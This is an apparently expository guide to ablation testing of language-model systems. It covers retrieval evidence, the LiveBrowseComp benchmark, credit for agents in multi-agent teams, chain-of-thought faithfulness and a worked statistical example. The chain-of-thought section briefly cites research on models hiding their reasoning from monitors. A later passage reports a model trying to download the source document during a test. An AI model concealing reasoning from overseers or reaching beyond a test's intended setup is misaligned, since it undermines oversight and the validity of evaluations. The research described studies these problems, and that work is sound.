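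Both measures need caution. A model can read three clues, work out a name that none of them contains, and search for it. The query would count as coming from the model, even though this is good research. An agent that finds a second page stating a fact already in its notes also has little reason to mention the fact again, so some of the "unused" evidence may be duplicates.

Prior knowledge can affect a search agent's run through its choice of query, which matters for ablation. An agent that already has a guess about which film a question describes will search for that film and find a page that confirms the guess. Removing the page may change the answer, which correctly shows that the agent needed confirmation. But the agent found the page only because it already had a good idea of the answer, and deleting search results cannot remove the knowledge that went into the query.

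### Questions about the last 90 days

To limit this knowledge, the researchers built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each need at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the set. They took events from six continuously updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They removed famous events, which models might learn about quickly, and facts that could soon change, such as box-office totals. Human writers then turned the remaining events into multi-step questions.

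One question describes a short art film released in March 2026, with clues about its themes and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method. Another question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 but asks for the year of an older one, so a model could still guess the answer. Reviewers searched for earlier pages that could replace the recent ones and discarded a question if they found substitutes for all of them. They also discarded any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

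The closed-book test supports the design. All the models scored below 2% without tools, compared with 20–44% on BrowseComp-Plus. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, while the same models scored 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 points |
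| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 points |

The paper's abstract gives the fall as 25–40 points, but its results for the 11 models range from 13.8 to 35.8, with an average of 28.6.

The researchers attribute the fall to the loss of prior knowledge. Their best evidence is a comparison with people, who solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried, in similar amounts of time. Agents also answered a cluster of BrowseComp questions after very few search rounds, as we would expect if they were checking a guess, and this cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

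However, I would not attribute the whole fall to prior knowledge. Recent pages about obscure events may be harder for a search engine to find, and all the models used the same search engine. If losing the benefit of prior knowledge were the main cause, models with higher closed-book scores should also fall further. MiniMax fell slightly less than GLM 5.1, although its closed-book score was almost twice as high. Across the six models with both figures, the correlation between closed-book score and fall is only about 0.3, but six models are too few to show much either way.

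The change in rankings is even weaker evidence. Scores on BrowseComp have a rank correlation of 0.87 with scores on its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with scores on LiveBrowseComp. With 11 models, this difference could easily arise by chance.

### Deleting an agent that others read

Several models can also work together, with one writing a plan, a second solving the problem and a third checking the solution. If a tester deletes the plan to measure what it contributes, the second model's prompt has a blank where the plan should be, which would never appear in a normal run.

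Chen and colleagues analyse the resulting bias. Let $V$ be the team's expected final score given what the later agent reads. The bias is the difference between its average with the message present and its average with the message deleted, and it has an upper limit:

$$B=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{deleted}}[V],\qquad |B|\le \text{range}(V)\times \text{TV}$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the deletion changes what the later agent reads, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If the later agent reads the plan word for word and the planner never sends a blank, TV is 1. The limit on the bias then depends only on how much the later agent's chance of success varies with what it reads. If that chance always stays between 50% and 80%, the bias can't exceed 30 percentage points, and it is zero if the agent does equally well with a blank. More runs give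 a more precise estimate of both averages but don't reduce the difference between them.

Whether this is a bias depends on the question. Chen and colleagues want to know what a particular message was worth compared with other messages that the same agent might have sent. Someone who is thinking of removing the agent wants to know the effect of its absence, and deletion measures that directly, provided that the rest of the team would really receive a blank. The following invented figures show how far the answers can differ:

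| What the second agent receives | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| The recorded plan | 75% |
| Other plans from the first agent, on average | 70% |
| A blank where the plan should be | 50% |
| No plan, with a prompt rewritten for one agent | 68% |

The recorded plan is 5 points better than a typical one, and deleting it lowers the score by 25 points. But the team does only 7 points better than the second agent alone with a suitable prompt, because that agent can solve most of the problems without a planner. A developer who took the 25-point drop as the value of having a planner would overestimate that value more than threefold.

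To estimate a message's value, Chen and colleagues restore the run to the point just before it, sample several alternatives from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish each version several times. On mathematics problems with a two-agent team, message rankings from four runs per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 runs. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so the four-run result could not have been much higher.

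The method worked much less well for the first agent in a chain of ten. Agreement between two halves of the data on the ranking of its messages was 0.01, compared with 0.64 in the two-agent team. This was mainly because the true differences between the messages almost vanished, though the noise also roughly doubled. The first agent only reads the problem, and the later agents also receive the original question, so they may recover from a poor first message. A tester who saw no effect there could not conclude that the later agents had ignored the first message.

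Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by having a model read the record of a single run, trace each scored point in the final answer to the messages that support it, and divide the credit using Shapley's rules. On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, the ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with Shapley values calculated from reruns. Leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.58 and took four times as many calls. However, the agents worked on separate parts of each question by design, so the test doesn't cover agents that respond to one another. The record also can't show prior knowledge, so an agent gets credit for stating a fact that the final agent already knew.

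In four more complex teams, Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the damage from removing each agent and from inserting false content into its output. On average, the scores correlated with the damage at 0.87 for strong false content and 0.81 for removal. Most of the gap came from a medical safety team, where the correlations were 0.87 and 0.67. They attribute such gaps to redundancy, because other agents can make up for a missing message. A false message still reaches the later agents, so inserting one has the same advantage over removing an agent that the substitution test has over deleting a document.

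### Removing a memory agent

In *DETOUR*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) removed one agent from a two-agent team and measured how much performance fell. The 1,011 questions are worded like those of a person trying to recall a name, such as a film title. The main agent can search the web and question a second agent, which sees a file of clues, usually an image, but not the answer. In one case, the user remembers that an actor in the film also played a man who lost his memory in an action thriller. The second agent's file shows an astronaut, and the answer is *The Martian*.

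| Model, text-only questions | With the memory agent | Without it | Fall | Messages to it per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 31.2% | 35.7 points | 4.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.0% | 24.4% | 34.6 points | 8.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 19.5% | 22.7 points | 1.92 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 45.6% | 26.6% | 19.1 points | 2.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1% | 10.8% | 12.4 points | 3.47 |
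| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7% | 8.5% | 8.2 points | 2.77 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 20.4% | 18.8% | 1.6 points | 0.25 |

The message counts cover all the questions that each model could attempt, including those with images for the models that accept them. Removing the memory agent lowered Qwen3's score only slightly because Qwen3 sent that agent just one message for every four questions. The agent's clues could have been just as useful to Qwen3 as to GPT-5, but a tester who looked only at the 1.6-point fall might wrongly conclude that they were worthless.

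Prior knowledge could explain some of the correct answers that remain. Li and colleagues found that the models often got these right by choosing the most popular option that fitted the question, which requires knowing what is popular. But the main agent could still search the web, so GPT-5's 31.2% combines answers it found, remembered and guessed. A third condition, with neither the memory agent nor the web, would measure how many questions the model could answer alone.

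How the researchers built the questions also affects the comparison. They let question writers check whether GPT-5 with web search could answer a question without the memory agent, and encouraged them to revise it if so. This partly screened the questions against GPT-5 but not against the other models, which may help explain why GPT-5 lost the most. The screen was far from complete, since GPT-5 still answered almost a third of the text-only questions without the memory agent.

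A bigger problem is that removing the memory agent also changed the main agent's instructions. The full team's prompt included a worked example and advice to think abstractly, while the runs without the memory agent used a prompt from an earlier benchmark. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tried 56 different worked examples on 100 questions. When only the example changed, GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 59.6%, and Kimi's from 27.0% to 68.4%. The memory agent probably does help, because all seven models did worse without it, but how much it helps is uncertain.

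A cleaner test would apply the unrelated-passage control to the memory agent, keeping the prompt and the agent but giving the agent the file from an unrelated question. The main agent could still ask as many questions and would get similar kinds of answers, but without the relevant clues. If accuracy fell as far as it did after removing the memory agent, the clues would account for the loss.

### Cutting out the written reasoning

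Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is also an input, because the model reads what it has written so far as it produces the next word. A tester can cut the text short, delete it or insert a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, that does not necessarily mean the original reasoning had no effect on the answer.

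Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for an answer immediately, added mistakes to it, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but more than 60% of the time on another, a set of algebra problems. They also reported that larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

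Prior knowledge is another possible explanation for that trend. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so more of its answers will stay the same when the tester removes the reasoning, whether or not the model had used it. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with other model families and corrected for their preference for certain answer letters. The corrected measure was closely related to accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74), so a test meant to detect unused reasoning had largely measured how well the models could answer the questions.

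Deleting a reasoning step from the text doesn't remove the information from the model either. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore trained open models to unlearn the information in a single reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. It often did, which is evidence that the step expressed something the model relied on. The method has the same limits as the unlearning described earlier.

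Reruns also cause a problem in tests of written reasoning, because a model that continues writing after a deletion may produce the missing step again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) generated the continuation repeatedly and rejected versions in which similar content returned. The models tended to rewrite deleted sentences that set out a plan, so a single deletion would have made these sentences look unimportant, but they had large effects when they did not return. The study also found that edits written by the researchers had smaller and less stable effects than alternatives the model generated itself.

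These results show that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the model ignored its written reasoning. If a model works out the moon's diameter in its fourth sentence and spends the next six checking it, cutting those six leaves the answer unchanged but doesn't show whether the model used the first four. If the answer stays the same with all ten sentences removed, the model didn't need to write them down, but as with documents, it may still have used them when they were there.

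Screening helps here too, if the tester tells the model to answer without written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They made tasks hard enough that the models had to reason in writing, and the models revealed much more of their reasoning than in earlier experiments with easier tasks.

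The tester may not be able to properly test a closed model by editing its written reasoning. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, and editing the summary doesn't change the reasoning the model used. Some also don't let users supply an edited chain of thought for the model to continue. The tester can usually still compare low and high reasoning settings, but this changes how much the model writes rather than removing a particular step, so it shows only whether more reasoning helps on average.

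## A worked test from the first run to the report

This case is invented, except for the results of named studies. A planetarium runs an assistant that answers visitors' questions from a library of documents. One document, D, is a commercial guide to planets and moons. Before renewing the licence for D, the planetarium wants to know whether the assistant uses it. A tester writes 400 questions, each of which can be answered with a number, date or name given in D. One is about the diameter of the Moon, and many are about moons that few visitors have heard of.

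The tester saves the documents that the search returns for each question, so that only D changes between runs. The assistant answers 352 questions correctly with D and 320 without it, a fall of 8 percentage points. When she reruns the full input as a control, 9 answers change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, leaving 351 correct. Removing an unrelated guide of the same length instead of D leaves 350 correct. Chance and a shorter input therefore explain little of the fall.

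### How precise is the 8-point fall?

The two totals don't settle this. The tester also needs $L$, the number of answers lost when she removes D, and $G$, the number gained. Here $L$ is 41 and $G$ is 9. With $n$ questions, a 95% confidence interval for the fall is

$$(\tilde p_L-\tilde p_G)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_L+\tilde p_G-(\tilde p_L-\tilde p_G)^2}{n+2}},\qquad \tilde p_L=\frac{L+1}{n+2},\quad \tilde p_G=\frac{G+1}{n+2}$$

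This gives 4.5 to 11.4 points. The formula is the Bonett-Price interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it for paired right-or-wrong answers, based on simulated evaluations with 100 questions or fewer. It also works for larger tests, though it matters more for the small groups below than for the full set. Arawjo advises against the popular bootstrap, which resamples the questions many times. On paired right-or-wrong data, no bootstrap interval contained the true difference as often as it should have, even with 100 questions.

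The same totals could come from 32 losses and no gains, which would narrow the interval to 5.2–10.7 points, or from 70 losses and 38 gains, which would widen it to 2.9–13.0 points. A reader who knows only the totals has to treat the two runs as separate samples. The formula for separate samples in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives 2.9–13.1 points. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) had to use an unpaired comparison to reanalyse the published scores of nine models because their answers to individual questions weren't public.

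These intervals assume the questions are independent. Suppose D has 100 entries and the tester wrote four questions about each. If the assistant tends to find or miss a whole entry, the four results are correlated. In the extreme case, where all four always match, 400 questions carry no more information than 100, and the interval doubles in width to about 1–15 points. Miller gives a formula that adjusts for such clusters. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a set with many questions about each passage. The rest of this example ignores clustering to keep the arithmetic short, but a real test should account for it.

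### The two groups

In the closed-book test, the tester gives the base model ten attempts at each question, with prompts that require an answer. She counts a question as known if any attempt is correct, which makes 240 known and 160 unknown. She then asks the unknown questions once more without documents, and the model gets 4 right. The table includes a later run in which she also removes the copies of D's facts.

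| Questions and removal | Correct before | Correct after | Lost | Gained | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, without D | 352 | 320 | 41 | 9 | 8.0 (4.5 to 11.4) |
| 240 known, without D | 235 | 233 | 5 | 3 | 0.8 (−1.7 to 3.4) |
| 160 unknown, without D | 117 | 87 | 36 | 6 | 18.75 (11.0 to 26.0) |
| 160 unknown, without D and its copies | 117 | 25 | 92 | 0 | 57.5 (49.0 to 64.6) |

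Almost all of the overall fall comes from the unknown questions. Among the known ones, only eight answers changed. If D made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the McNemar test uses the probability of a split at least as uneven as 5–3 in eight coin tosses. The exact two-sided p-value is $2\times(1+8+28+56)/256=0.73$. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly three gains, $56/256=0.22$, which leaves 0.51.

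Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version because the exact test is too cautious. In a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039, on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold. The mid-p test kept the rate of false alarms below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined.

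A p-value of 0.51 doesn't show that D has no effect on known questions, because the interval includes falls of up to 3.4 points. If answers changed this rarely, the tester would need about 650 known questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 2 points.

### Removing the copies

An automatic search, followed by a check of each candidate passage, finds copies of D's facts for 104 of the 160 unknown questions. Removing these copies along with D reduces correct answers from 117 to 25. As a control, the tester removes D and, instead of the copies, an equal amount of unrelated text. This leaves 86 correct answers, almost the same as removing D alone.

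All 36 answers lost without D are among the 92 lost without D and its copies. The other 56 survived the first removal but not the second, so they needed the fact but not D itself. They make up 48% of the 117 correct answers. For a single percentage like this, the tester can use the Wilson interval, where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $z$ is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

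The result is 39–57%. If the tester had stopped after removing D, she could have mistaken roughly half of the correct answers in this group for answers that didn't depend on the documents.

### The 25 answers that survived

The tester reads the remaining input for each of the 25 questions. In nine cases, the input still contains the fact in a form the search missed, such as a diameter in miles or a label inside a diagram. In two more, the assistant could have worked out the answer from it, for example by doubling a radius.

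Four of the remaining 14 questions have only a few plausible answers, such as which planet a moon orbits, so the assistant may have guessed. The tester can roughly estimate the rate of lucky guesses from the 43 unknown questions the assistant got wrong with the full input. None of them became right after she removed D and its copies. The simplest formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would put the rate at zero with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about such intervals when a model gets every question right or wrong, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 43 runs from 0 to 8.2%. At 8.2%, about 10 of the 117 answers could have stayed right by luck. The true limit may be higher, because the 43 questions may be harder to guess than the others.

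Imperfect screening could explain some of the last ten. The tester asks each of these questions another 20 times without documents, this time giving the guide's title and allowing more reasoning. The model answers six of them correctly at least once. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares the same models on closed-book questions with reasoning on and off, and presents reasoning as a way to help models recall knowledge in their weights, so the first screen may have allowed too little reasoning. Four of the 25 answers remain unexplained.

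The mixture will differ between models. Yuan and colleagues read the answers that the models still gave after the only known source for each was covered. They attributed 3 of InternVL3's 11 such answers to guessing and none to recall. For GPT-6.1 Sol, they found some recall but no guessing.

If the tester now removes the overlooked text and all 11 affected answers fail, 14 correct answers remain and the fall grows from 57.5 to 64.4 points. She should report the new figure beside the old one and explain that she calculated it after seeing the results. Yuan and colleagues did this when their validity check failed. Excluding the questions whose fact was still in the input would have lowered the two failing models' survival rates to 6.5% and 9.4%, well within the 20% limit. They published those figures but still reported the check as failed.

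### Changing the facts

For each of the 240 known questions, the tester replaces the correct value with a plausible false one in D and in every copy she can find. The assistant then gives the false value for 190 questions and the original for 30. The other 20 are undetermined because the assistant gives both values, gives neither or declines to answer.

Of the 220 decided cases, 86% follow the edit, with a Wilson interval of 81–90%. Abbas and colleagues measured a similar share, 191 out of 220 (87%), for claims their model already knew. With the undetermined answers included, the share would be 79% if none of them followed the edit and 87.5% if all of them did. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens this range to 74–91%.

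Even that range doesn't include the effect of choosing different false values. Abbas and colleagues say the same of their own intervals, since they used only one set of random replacements. The tester should also read a sample of the labels. In one case from Abbas and colleagues, the program searched for "1982" and found it inside "1982-83". In the worked test, some of the 30 answers that kept the original value may have come from overlooked copies, because the search had missed nine in the other group.

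Removing D barely affected performance on the known questions, yet the assistant followed most of the edits. These results are compatible because the first shows only that the model can answer those questions without D.

### What each pattern of results permits

The first four rows of the table cover questions that the assistant answered correctly with the full input. The last three cover all 240 known questions, including the five it got wrong. About 2% of answers changed from right to wrong in the rerun, so a conclusion about any single question would need several runs.

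| Result | Cases | Was D necessary? | Did the answer depend on the inputs stating the fact? | Which source did the model use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, lost without D | 36 | Yes | Yes, if removing unrelated text has no such effect | D contributed, perhaps together with other inputs |
| Unknown, lost only without D and its copies | 56 | No | Yes, with the same condition | D, a copy or several of them |
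| Unknown, survives both removals | 25 | No | Undecided until the tester has ruled out missed copies and inference | Undecided |
| Known, survives without D | 230 | No | Not tested | Undecided |
| Known, follows the false value | 190 | Not tested | The edited answer did | The edited documents, but only for the edited answer |
| Known, keeps the original value | 30 | Not tested | Not shown | Memory or a missed copy for the edited run, undecided for the original |
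| Known, undetermined after the edit | 20 | Not tested | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these patterns shows that the model ignored D, or that it read a fact in D rather than in a copy. The tester could put a different false value in each document and see which value the assistant repeats. That would show which document the assistant follows when they disagree, but it may follow a different one when they agree.

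The 86% also doesn't mean that 86% of the original answers came from the documents, because a model that first answered from memory may have switched only because the edited text contradicted that answer. The tester can't tell from any of the patterns whether D is a good citation, but can check by reading D.

The planetarium can still decide whether to cancel the licence. For a similar mix of questions, losing D would lower accuracy by about 8 points, mostly on obscure facts. If it cancels, it should keep the documents that repeat D's facts. Losing those too would lower accuracy by about 23 points overall, even if the known questions were unaffected. The substitution test suggests that an error in both D and those documents would usually reach visitors. It doesn't show what would happen if the error were only in D, since the tester never edited D alone.

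### What the report must state

Another tester should be able to repeat the experiment, and small differences in the set-up can matter. In one early configuration, Yuan and colleagues left the model's tools switched on, and the model tried to download the source document. They discarded all the outputs from that configuration. They reported the exact model name and the date of the queries, and noted that the interface offered no fixed version of the model.

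Grading needs the same care. The planetarium's answers are short enough for a program to mark, but many tests use a second model as a judge. Arawjo shows that a judge's scores aren't safe to analyse directly, even when they agree closely with human grades. For numerical ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. For right-or-wrong scores, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. In an ablation test, if removing D makes the answers shorter, a judge that prefers longer answers could create an apparent effect. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample, using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the full result. His software requires at least 15 human grades for this correction.

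A report should state:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the instructions, the reasoning setting and the available tools;
- what the tester removed, what took its place, and the results of the rerun and the unrelated removal;
- the screening rule, including the number of attempts, whether the model could decline, the cut-off, and the fresh result on the questions that passed;
- the results for known and unknown questions separately, with the answers lost and gained, the confidence intervals and any clusters of related questions;
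- how the tester found the copies, how many she removed, how much text this took out, and what she learned about the answers that survived;
- how she chose the false values and where she inserted them, with separate counts of answers that followed the edit, kept the original or were undetermined, and of any objections to the edited text;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often a human check disagreed;
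- which criteria she set before the runs, which of them failed, and which analyses she added afterwards.
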